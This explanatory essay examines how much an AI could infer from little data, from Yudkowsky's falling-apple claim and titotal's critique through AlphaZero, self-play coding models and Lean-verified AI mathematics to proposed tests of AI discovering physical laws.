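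| Effect | Change in the apple's final position |
|---|---|
| air resistance | about 4 millimetres |
| the increase in gravity on the way down | about 50 nanometres |
| relativistic corrections | less than 1 nanometre |
| the pull of another apple half a metre away | about 0.003 nanometres |

The camera can detect changes of about 0.1 millimetres, or 100,000 nanometres. It could detect air resistance over a full metre, but nothing else in the table. To detect the increase in gravity, the reasoner would also have to know the air resistance to better than one part in 70,000.

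The apples in the last row are titotal's example. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, so each accelerates at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second per second. Titotal's figure for the acceleration is ten times too small, apparently because titotal did not divide the force by the mass. Alone in empty space, the apples would meet after about 30 hours, not the five days that titotal gives. The mistake does not affect the argument, since a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, several billion times the attraction. Averaging over a huge number of videos might not reveal the attraction, because the air flowing around two apples could also push them slightly together.

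The post goes too far, however, in arguing that two apples falling side by side are evidence against Newton. His law does not specify how strong gravity is. If the gravitational constant were ten million times larger and the Earth ten million times lighter, the apples would fall just as they do now, and the gap between them would shrink by only about a twentieth of a millimetre during the fall, which a webcam would also miss. The video is therefore consistent with Newton's law, but it gives no sign that apples attract each other.

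A Newtonian explanation also needs an enormous unseen mass, about 6 × 10²⁵ times that of the apple. Titotal notes some simpler explanations. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull everything with a constant force, or objects might naturally accelerate downwards. A preference for simplicity favours these, although unseen masses sometimes turn out to be real. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where the French mathematician Urbain Le Verrier had calculated an unseen planet must be. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers never found it.

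Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and the pull of the known planets explains all but 43 arcseconds per century of this rotation. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. The post gives 38, Le Verrier's figure from 1859.) General relativity explains the rest without a new planet. It also predicts that light grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, and astronomers measured this bending during the eclipse of 1919.

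A video of an apple shows nothing comparable. Light crossing a one-metre scene drops by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, a small fraction of the width of a proton. A view of the night sky would hardly help, because the Sun's gravity shifts the apparent position of a star 90 degrees away from it by about 0.004 arcseconds, while one pixel of a typical webcam covers about 100 arcseconds.

### Why millions of pixels do not help

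Three uncompressed high-definition frames contain about 150 million bits, but that is only an upper limit on what anyone can learn from them. They may not be enough to pick out even a theory that takes a few thousand bits to write down. As titotal points out, a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on in a dark room is no more informative than a Game Boy camera. The frames change the odds between two theories only if one theory made them more probable than the other did, however sharp the picture is.

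Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it would lead to different data. The apple's acceleration equals *GM*/*R*², where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the Earth's mass and *R* is the distance to its centre. A perfect measurement of the acceleration would determine this combination but none of the three quantities separately. For example, an Earth with four times the mass and twice the radius would give the apple the same acceleration.

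The bend in the blade of grass is ambiguous in a similar way. It depends on the blade's weight relative to its stiffness, so a stiffer blade under stronger gravity could look exactly the same. The reasoner also doesn't know the grass's density or cell structure.

Yudkowsky accepted in *That Alien Message* that a bit cannot carry information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, and that repeating a message adds no information. He argued that an ideal reasoner could use even the slightest correlation. That is true, but a very slight correlation provides very little information. Suppose the reasoner wants to know whether gravity is constant or follows Newton's law, and can measure the end of each one-metre fall to within 0.1 millimetres. The two theories' predictions differ by about 50 nanometres, so each measurement provides about two ten-millionths of a bit on average. Collecting one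 bit would take about five million falls, even if the air were perfectly still and every error were random.

Distinguishing Newton's theory of gravity from Einstein's in this way would take almost 30 billion falls for each bit of evidence. Even that many would fail in practice, because the relativistic correction is nearly constant throughout the fall and so looks the same as the effect of a slightly heavier Earth.

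### Isolating a variable

In 1797 and 1798 the English scientist Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory. He hung a horizontal rod from a wire, with a small lead ball at each end, and placed a lead ball of about 158 kilograms near each small one. The wire supported the weight of the rod and small balls, so only sideways forces could turn the rod. Cavendish moved the large balls from one side of the small ones to the other, which reversed their pull and left most other influences unchanged. He enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts and watched it through telescopes from outside the room.

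The force on each small ball was only about a ten-millionth of a newton, but this was more than 50,000 times the force between two apples. Cavendish used this force to calculate the Earth's average density to within about 1% of the modern value. A longer video of ordinary objects could not have replaced the experiment, because nothing in it would have varied the attraction while holding everything else steady.

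This supports titotal's view that observations have to suit the question. But titotal also claims that nobody could work out the laws of physics without experiments, which is too strong for gravity, because the relevant quantity sometimes varies without anyone intervening. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple is, and its acceleration towards the Earth is about 3,600 times smaller. Newton used this comparison as evidence that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. The three frames don't cover a wide enough range of distances to show this.

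Three observations can be enough to predict an object's motion for someone who already knows the law that governs it. In 1801 astronomers lost sight of the newly discovered asteroid Ceres when it passed into the Sun's glare. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out its orbit from three of the recorded positions, and astronomers found it again close to where he predicted. Each position consists of two angles, so he had six numbers, which is how many are needed to specify an orbit around the Sun. But Gauss already knew the laws of Kepler and Newton, which he could not have worked out from those six numbers.

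### What people might have overlooked

Yudkowsky's complaint that people use data inefficiently is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes scientists have already extracted everything from their observations. Gauss, for example, calculated far more from a few old measurements than others had managed to.

Even in his story, the scientists need observations as well as intelligence. The flickering stars transmit a series of pictures of an alien world. After ten years with the first picture, the scientists have two leading theories, one involving a five-dimensional space and the other a grid of cells that follow simple rules. The second picture refutes the cell theory. The third contains the first information about acceleration and forces a major change to the surviving theory. The pictures look almost exactly as predicted only from the fifth onwards. Since Yudkowsky invented both the pictures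 and the discoveries, the story illustrates his view but is not evidence for it.

His defenders also point out that a video contains much more than the apple's path. In a 2008 comment on the essay, a reader called Marcello listed what a falling rock might reveal, including the density of the air, the structure of the camera and the composition of the rock and the light source. Some of this is plausible. Shadows indicate where the light comes from, and titotal agrees that two frames of a slightly rotating apple could suggest solid objects in three dimensions. The 4-millimetre effect of air resistance in the table would also be visible in a longer video, but it would reveal only a combination of the air's density and the apple's size, shape and mass.

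Identifying materials from their colours is less realistic. Atoms absorb and emit light at characteristic wavelengths, but an ordinary camera reduces all the light at each pixel to three numbers, for red, green and blue. Infinitely many mixtures of wavelengths produce the same three numbers. Physicists worked out the laws of light, then special relativity from those laws, and finally general relativity, in roughly that order. A reasoner trying to follow the same route from the picture would lack their measurements of electricity, magnetism and the speed of light, which no webcam provides.

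### Short theories and long scenes

Another defence is that general relativity is simple. Einstein's field equations fit on one line, and some defenders estimate that a program for the theory would take fewer than 10,000 bits. One reader of titotal's post argued that general relativity might be as simple as Newton's theory to a mind that found curved geometry as natural as we find flat space. Both theories predict almost the same force between everyday objects, so the reader saw no reason to treat Newton's as the default.

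The post's author replied that Newton's theory needs fewer symbols and less code, and that anyone simulating an apple in a room would use neither theory, just a constant downward force. The reader objected, correctly, that this confuses the program that is easiest to run with the shortest one, since Solomonoff induction ignores running time. But a constant downward force is also shorter to state than either theory in any ordinary language, and it predicts the same three frames. If general relativity takes even 100 bits more to state than a constant force, its prior weight is about 10³⁰ times smaller, and the apple's motion does not reduce that difference.

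A hypothesis must also contain more than the laws. To predict a video, a program must describe how the laws produce these particular pixels. It must specify the camera's position and lens, the file format, the light source, and the apple with all its spots and blemishes. Another reader observed that this part is likely to be far longer than the laws. Because Solomonoff induction penalises every bit equally, it might give more weight to a program with more complicated laws if they made the scene easier to describe.

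The pictures of an apple and some grass in titotal's post are computer graphics, made by programs that did not include Newtonian gravity or general relativity. A reasoner that confidently inferred either theory from them would have been wrong about how they were made.

One possible answer comes from Yudkowsky, who imagined a reasoner with infinite computing power that simulates every universe with simple laws and searches them for places where its data would appear. It could specify the laws and the apple's location instead of describing the apple spot by spot. About 330 bits are enough to pick out one cubic metre of the observable universe and one thirtieth of a second of its history. The reasoner would also have to specify the chance events that led to this particular apple, and nobody knows how many bits that would take. If the total were small enough, the reasoner might favour our universe's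 laws over a program that merely draws apples.

This is the best case for the strong reading, and titotal's calculations do not rule it out. One commenter argued similarly that apples are alive, so a universe that contains them needs suitable chemistry. But that is mainly evidence for quantum mechanics, which explains why atoms are stable. Nobody has shown that apples could not grow in a universe with Newtonian gravity. A perfect reasoner might still favor general relativity because it fits better with the rest of physics, but that support would come from comparing whole systems of laws, and the apple's fall would contribute almost nothing. No one has calculated the weights, and they would depend on the choice of programming language.

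A real machine could not carry out this search in any case. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), a reply by a pseudonymous computer scientist, distinguishes what data imply from what a reasoner can work out in the time available. It argues that even if three frames did imply the law of gravity, a machine starting with no knowledge could not find it quickly, because each inference has to build on earlier ones. That is plausible, but the writer does not show how many steps are needed and admits that the number might be small.

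The weak reading holds up, because a superintelligence that had explored mathematics widely could easily be considering general relativity among millions of theories, and three frames would give it no reason to discard the theory. It would have had no reason to do so before the first frame either, so seeing the apple makes little difference. The strong reading is false for any machine that could be built and unproved for an ideal reasoner with infinite computing power.

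Arthur Frost's 2024 video adaptation of the story, which Yudkowsky reviewed, leaves out the sentence about the apple. Its civilisation works out the physics of another universe from four pictures, about 16 million bits in total, over four decades. The narrator says the scientists began by assuming that some mathematical regularity governed the pictures and that its patterns would tend to be simple, an assumption they did not learn from the pictures.

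## What can a machine work out with no data about the world?

A machine can learn chess from the rules, or prove a theorem from axioms, without observing anything. Information theory seems to imply that it learns nothing by doing so.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured the information in an outcome by how improbable it is. An outcome with probability *P* carries log₂(1/*P*) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit and an outcome that is certain carries none. If the premises of a valid argument are certain, its conclusion is certain too, so by this measure the conclusion adds no information.

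A related theorem, the data-processing inequality, covers uncertain data. Suppose *W* is a fact about the world, *X* is some data about it, and *Y* is the output of a calculation that uses only *X*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*)

where *I*(*X*; *W*) is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *W*. The average of a month's thermometer readings, for example, cannot contain more information about the weather than the readings themselves.

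People plainly learn things from proofs. But D'Agostino (2017) quotes a dilemma from the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel: an inference is invalid if its premises do not already contain its conclusion, and seems useless if they do. The logician Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction".

### What follows and what a reasoner knows

The dilemma disappears if the reasoner has limited time, because it then does not know everything that follows from what it knows. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. The rules of arithmetic had always implied this, but Cole reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding the factors. Anyone can check the multiplication by hand in a few minutes.

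Floridi and D'Agostino (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, point out that the idea that deduction adds nothing is hard to reconcile with how difficult logicians know it to be. No program can tell, for every argument in first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether the conclusion follows. Even in propositional logic, there is probably no fast method that works for every case. They propose a series of weaker, tractable logics that differ in how many temporary assumptions a reasoner may nest. B follows directly from "A or B" and "not A", but getting C from "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C" takes a temporary assumption, because the reasoner has to try each case.

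Hintikka's own solution was to define "surface information", which deduction can increase. He thought an inference was informative if it had to bring new individuals into the argument, much as a proof in geometry may need an extra line in the diagram. But propositional logic has no individuals, and some of its problems are extremely hard, so his account leaves much unexplained. D'Agostino and Larese (2023) also find technical problems with it, and instead extend the approach based on temporary assumptions to first-order logic.

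### Information for a limited observer

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, offer a measure that takes the observer's computing time into account. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit *T*, and pick the program *P* with the smallest total of

(length of *P* in bits) + (average of log₂ 1/*P*(*X*))

The length of the winning program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure an observer with this much time can learn. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the amount of information in the data that still looks random to that observer.

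Computation can increase the entropy of data for an observer with limited computing time. A pseudorandom generator turns a secret *k*-bit number into a longer output of *n* bits. By Shannon's measure, the output contains only those *k* bits of information. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, it contains nearly *n* bits of apparent randomness and almost no structure.

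Computing can also produce structure. Researchers trained language models to predict cellular automata similar to the Game of Life, but with a single row of cells. Each model received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule for each cell | What the model learned | Apparent randomness | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15: take the opposite of the left neighbour's state | the answer, almost at once | low | low |
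| 30: a rule that produces chaotic patterns | nothing useful | high | low |
| 54: switch if at least one neighbour is on | more and more as training continued | medium | high |

Rule 15 is easy to predict because 48 steps move the pattern 48 cells to the right. Rule 54 is just as short to state, but it produces moving shapes that interact, and a model can learn how they behave without simulating every step. An observer with unlimited time would gain nothing from learning that behavior, since it could run the rule.

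A model may even need more structure than the process that generated its data. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. The novelist may have chosen the murderer before writing the clues, but a model that predicts the name at the end has to infer it from them. Training on human text could therefore teach a model skills that the writers did not use.

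These measurements are estimates based on neural networks, because nobody can search through all programs. Researchers have proved fairly little about how large epiplexity can be. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues show that it can grow with the logarithm of the data's length, which is far less than the megabytes of structure in a trained network. They also warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee that what a model learns will help with a particular task.

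The data-processing inequality still limits what a machine can find out about the world. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) argues for training financial risk models on simulated market crises. A model trained only on the simulated prices can learn a lot by working out the patterns behind them. But those patterns come from the simulator, so if its programmers left out a kind of crash that happens in real markets, no amount of simulation will reveal it.

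### Chess from the rules alone

In chess this problem does not arise, because the rules are all there is to simulate. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game from its rules, without seeing a single human game. It used a neural network that looked at a position and estimated how promising each move was and who would win. The network started with random weights, and AlphaZero improved it by repeating three steps:

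1. Search ahead from the current position, using the network's estimates to decide which moves to explore. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone.
2. Play both sides of the game to the end in this way.
3. Adjust the network so that its estimates are closer to the moves the search chose and to the final result.

After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time. It won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the rest. Critics complained about Stockfish's settings, but AlphaZero also won a longer match in 2018 under fairer conditions. AlphaZero did not win through speed, since it examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

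The same design also learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing system could be both general and strong. AlphaZero's designers could not have told it how to play at that level, which counts against Ada Lovelace's view that machines can do only what people know how to order them to do.

People supplied AlphaZero's network design, its learning method and the rules of each game. It could use the rules to determine with certainty the effect of every move and the result of every finished game. A robot that had to pick up the pieces would also have needed data about its own arm.

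### A language model that sets its own exercises

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, applied self-play to programming. One language model both invents the exercises and solves them. It writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to recover whichever part is missing:

- Given the program and the input, it predicts the output.
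- Given the program and the output, it finds an input that produces that output.
- Given some inputs and outputs and a short description, it writes a program, which must also work on pairs it has not seen.

Running the code shows whether an answer is right. The model gets a reward of 1 for a correct solution. For inventing an exercise, it gets 1 minus its own success rate on that exercise, so one it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75. It gets nothing for inventing exercises it always or never solves. Zhao and colleagues accepted only programs that gave the same output twice, because answers are harder to check when a program's output varies randomly. The only example they supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

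The table gives the average of each model's scores on standard coding and mathematics tests, in per cent.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion weights | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion weights | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion weights | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The best comparable 7-billion-weight model, trained on 57,000 selected problems, scored 48.6. Most of the 7-billion-weight Coder model's improvement was in mathematics, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though all the exercises were about code.

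But the "zero" in the title refers only to this last stage of training. The Qwen2.5 models had already learned from trillions of tokens of text, much of it written by people, including code and mathematics. Llama, which started much weaker, gained far less than a Qwen model of similar size. The developer's instruction-trained version of the general 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored 46.7, so self-play may largely have brought out abilities that were already there. Absolute Zero is therefore better evidence that a model trained on human text can keep improving without more of it, while AlphaZero is the better example of learning from rules alone.

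### Mathematics in 2026

Language models later produced new mathematics. Understanding AI dates the run of major results from May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July Levent Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when systems of polynomials can be inverted. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 more results at once.

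A result from August shows how such a system can build on human work with very little human direction. The Riemann hypothesis states that certain points where a function equals zero all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and an unreleased version of Claude raised this to 67.2%. Anthropic says that an employee who was not a mathematician had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work, while the employee mostly sent encouragement. The proof drew heavily on a paper from 2000 by Enrico Bombieri and a recent line of work by other mathematicians. Claude's contribution was to see how to combine them.

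Alpöge directed the search for the full proof much more closely. The timeline in his statement, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, runs from an OpenAI result on October 6 to a more general version of the hypothesis on November 16. The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler counterpart of the problem. Stepanov's method counts points by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if every point is a zero ten times over, there are at most ten points.

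Finding repeated zeros involves calculus, and there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the substitute for differentiation, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. To study the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested √*X* lifts, or 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge says Claude made tens of such contributions and "far outpaced me" near the end. He admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

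Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes University of Waterloo mathematician Michael Rubinstein's 15-step account of the proof. A central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. These requirements conflict because, for example, a whole number divisible by 2¹⁰ is either zero or at least 1,024 in size.

Claude made no new observations of the world, but it had learned from centuries of mathematics and had a mathematician to guide it. In Shannon's sense, the mathematical literature added no information about whether the hypothesis was true, because the axioms already settled that, but it did save computing time. Trying every possible text would have been hopeless, since with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 characters.

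### Cheap and exact checks

AlphaZero, Absolute Zero and the Riemann proof all relied on a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right. The verifiers were the rules of chess, a Python interpreter and Lean, respectively. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in his slides that "an AI said so" is not mathematics without the verifier.

A verifier has to use little compute because a system may need to try many ideas, and it has to be exact because most of them are wrong. Suppose a model writes a million attempted proofs and one is correct. An exact checker will find the correct proof, while a reviewer who wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand will return about 1,000 bad proofs along with it.

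Lean meets both requirements. The work on the Riemann proof took about six weeks, but Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. In a joint statement reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the hypothesis was stated correctly, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that the proof was valid. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Those guarantees assume set theory, since Gödel's theorem implies that such a system cannot prove its own consistency without outside assumptions.

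Automatic checking also makes a proof safe to revise. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that within five days Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had cut the 17 million lines to about 76,000. Lean would have rejected any change that broke the argument.

Until recently, the laborious part was translating mathematics into Lean. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that Lean contains few theorems from theoretical computer science because their "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one, is very large. AI has greatly reduced the work of translation. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has a five-year grant to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and in 2026 dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Buzzard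 said the result taught us nothing about mathematics. Running a proof through a verifier confirms that the theorem follows, but doesn't show whether anyone needed the proof or why the theorem is true.

People must also make sure the verifier is checking the right thing. On November 29 the organisation Axiom Math extended the Riemann result to a wider family of functions. Root.cz notes that this version takes three known theorems as extra axioms. Lean can confirm that the result follows from them, but somebody has to check that the axioms match the published theorems.

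Outside mathematics, a machine can get furthest without data in theoretical computer science, because results there are also theorems. Programmers can check software just as strictly when they can specify exactly what it should do, as with a sorting routine. Engineers can test a chip or a wing in a simulator before building it, because they know the relevant physics well. But simulators are approximate, and a system that searches for high-scoring designs may find ones that exploit the simulator's errors.

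In most of biology, medicine and the social sciences, no program can check whether a new idea is right. Researchers have to run an experiment or wait for events, and the results are often uncertain. A large clinical trial can take years, and under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, up to one useless drug in 20 would appear to work. An AI system might propose a million drugs in an afternoon, but it could learn from trials of only a small fraction of them.

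## Can AI discover physical laws, and how much experiment does it need?

Lean can confirm that a prediction follows from Einstein's equations, but only measurements can show that the equations describe gravity. Researchers have tried two main ways to test whether AI could discover such laws. Some withhold a known discovery from a model and see whether it can make the discovery from older evidence. Others invent a world with its own laws and ask a model to work them out.

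### The Einstein test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed training an AI system on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it came up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it did, he said, "it's AGI" (artificial general intelligence), according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark*. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* reports that he added that current systems do not generate hypotheses of this calibre.

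According to NewsNowGr's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that Einstein was so exceptional that the test defines superintelligence rather than general intelligence. Hassabis could reply that he defines general intelligence as having all the cognitive abilities people have, including Einstein's. But almost no physicist of 1911 would have passed the test, so failing it is weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence in the ordinary sense.

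The cutoff year also matters. Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to calculate how much the Sun should bend starlight. A system trained on everything up to 1911 would still have to find the mathematics of curved spacetime, which took Einstein years, but it would get the central physical idea from those two papers. Testing whether a system could come up with that idea itself would require training data that stops before 1907.

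David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld set out a more detailed protocol in May 2026:

1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. Experts choose a past breakthrough and assemble everything people knew before it. The system gets no other outside knowledge.
3. The testers describe the problems that scientists faced at the time, without drawing attention to clues whose importance became clear only later.
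4. The system can request experiments. Human assistants supply the results of any that were feasible at the time.
5. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or goes beyond it.

The fourth step makes this a different test from Hassabis's, because the system can collect evidence that nobody had thought to collect. The examiners also know how later experiments turned out, which scientists at the time could not. Einstein calculated in 1911 that the Sun would deflect light grazing it by 0.83 arcseconds, about half the correct value, so examiners could tell at once whether a system had got only as far as he had by then.

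### Training on old text

Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. Scanned books carry library stamps, catalogue entries and notes by modern editors. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model called Talkie-1930 that correctly named who was US president in 1936, although its training text was meant to stop at 1930.

Teaching a historical model to answer questions can introduce more leaks, because developers usually get a modern model to write or grade the example answers. Luo and colleagues avoided this in their model, TypewriterLM, by building every example answer from words in a pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the".

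Michael Hla's project, Machina Mirabilis, is the best-known attempt at the test so far. Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion weights on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then showed it the observations behind relativity and quantum theory. Berecki reports in *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* that the model discovered neither theory.

We can learn little from this about what AI can do, because the model was very weak. Luo and colleagues tested several historical models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Guessing gets about 25% of them right.

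| Model | Training text | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700 to 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The questions use modern language, which puts the historical models at a disadvantage. Even so, a model that did no better than guessing on the harder school questions had no realistic chance of discovering relativity.

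A much larger historical model would run short of text. Luo and colleagues collected about 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens for each weight, so this is enough for a model of only 2.7 billion weights, though developers can train a larger one by using the same text more than once. Papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of the collection, and Einstein and many of the physicists he learned from wrote in German.

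### Disguised discoveries

A modern model avoids the shortage of text, but its training data already describes the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try to get around this by removing the specialist terms and presenting landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles. If the model does not recognise the puzzle, it has to reconstruct the solution.

It is hard to prevent a model from recognizing known theories. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 20 billion weights saw pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, and had to choose the one that reinterpreted the known facts. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names and 48% when it did not, about the same as guessing.

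Relativity was the exception. The model got it right every time, even without the names, because it could recognise the theory from the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2). The experiment used one small model and 60 trials per condition, so it is weak evidence about how well the best systems reason. But it suggests that relativity, the most popular subject for such tests, is especially hard to disguise.

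Some researchers start with a program that has no knowledge of physics. *AI-Newton* (2025) presents a system that rediscovered Newton's second law, his law of gravitation and several conservation laws from a supplied set of experiments. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) cautions that the people who build such programs know what they hope to find, and may unintentionally choose a representation that makes it easy to find. AI-Newton, for example, expresses its hypotheses in a special-purpose language for physics, so its designers had already partly decided what a law could look like.

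Accurate predictions do not prove that a model has found a law either. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes how Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets and then tested whether it had learned Newton's mechanics. It predicted orbits well. But when the researchers trained it further to predict forces, its predicted forces did not follow Newton's law, and the best-fitting formula changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Kepler also described orbits accurately without a law of force, but he knew he still needed to explain them.

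### Can language models invent explanations?

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that discovery requires abduction and that language models lack it. He uses Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from accepted rules, and induction generalises from many cases. Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising, as Le Verrier did when he inferred an unseen planet from oddities in the orbit of Uranus.

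The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy accepts that models can pick the likeliest of several known explanations, much as a doctor makes a diagnosis. He also thinks that a model given Einstein's principles could plausibly derive general relativity. Later results support him on deduction. In a test reported in Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems. But Zahavy denies that a language model could have come up with Einstein's principles.

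Zahavy argues that the data gave Einstein almost no reason to replace Newton's theory. Experiments had shown that an object's resistance to acceleration matches the pull of gravity on it to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers attributed it to another planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any errors to reduce. Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a sealed box accelerating through space, who would feel exactly what people feel under gravity. Zahavy concludes that an AI system needs something similar, and suggests simulated worlds in which it can intervene, such as later versions of DeepMind's Genie.

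Apart from its prediction errors, Newton's theory also contradicted special relativity, another successful theory. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, whereas special relativity does not allow any influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy himself thinks an AI system could detect such contradictions, though he rightly says that finding one does not show how to resolve it. Yet the equality that Einstein used was in physics textbooks, so a reader of texts could have wondered why two quantities with different definitions always had the same value.

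The argument that Einstein needed a body is weaker. He had never been in a box accelerating through space, and his readers could understand the thought experiment from a written description. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, give the counterexample of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light in units of *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is the light's frequency and *h* is a constant. No bodily experience suggested this. They also cite a reply by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, treating gravity as the effect of a massless particle. But Feynman already knew the answer and used quantum field theory, which did not exist in 1915.

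Balani and Panda's own explanation is that models lack physical consequences for their mistakes. They argue that Planck's idea came from an unacceptable prediction of infinite energy, not from data. This does not fit the history well, because in October 1900 Planck found a formula that matched new measurements of the light from hot objects, and he introduced the energy units two months later to justify it. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, class his early formula with Kepler's laws, as an equation that fitted the data but had no underlying principle. A program can also reject a hypothesis that leads to infinities even if its mistakes have no physical consequences for it.

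None of this proves that language models can make the jump. Zahavy would predict Hla's result, but so would anyone who had seen the model's scores on school science. A fairer test needs a capable model and laws that it cannot recall from its training data.

### Unfamiliar laws on paper

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) tested three leading models on this kind of problem. In one invented world, a push determines an object's speed instead of its acceleration, so *F* = *mv* replaces *F* = *ma*. The models read 12 observations in everyday language, such as that a block moves at full speed as soon as somebody starts to pull it. They had to find a set of rules that explained all the observations without using words such as "acceleration" or "inertia", turn those rules into a precise theory, and predict what would happen in new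 situations. They could not do experiments.

| Model | Found suitable rules | Passed every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 of 5 attempts | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Gemini usually went back to *F* = *ma*, while Claude and GPT-5.5 found the unfamiliar law every time. Claude's failures came from errors in making its rules precise, and GPT-5.5's came from correct rules that were repetitive or poorly organised.

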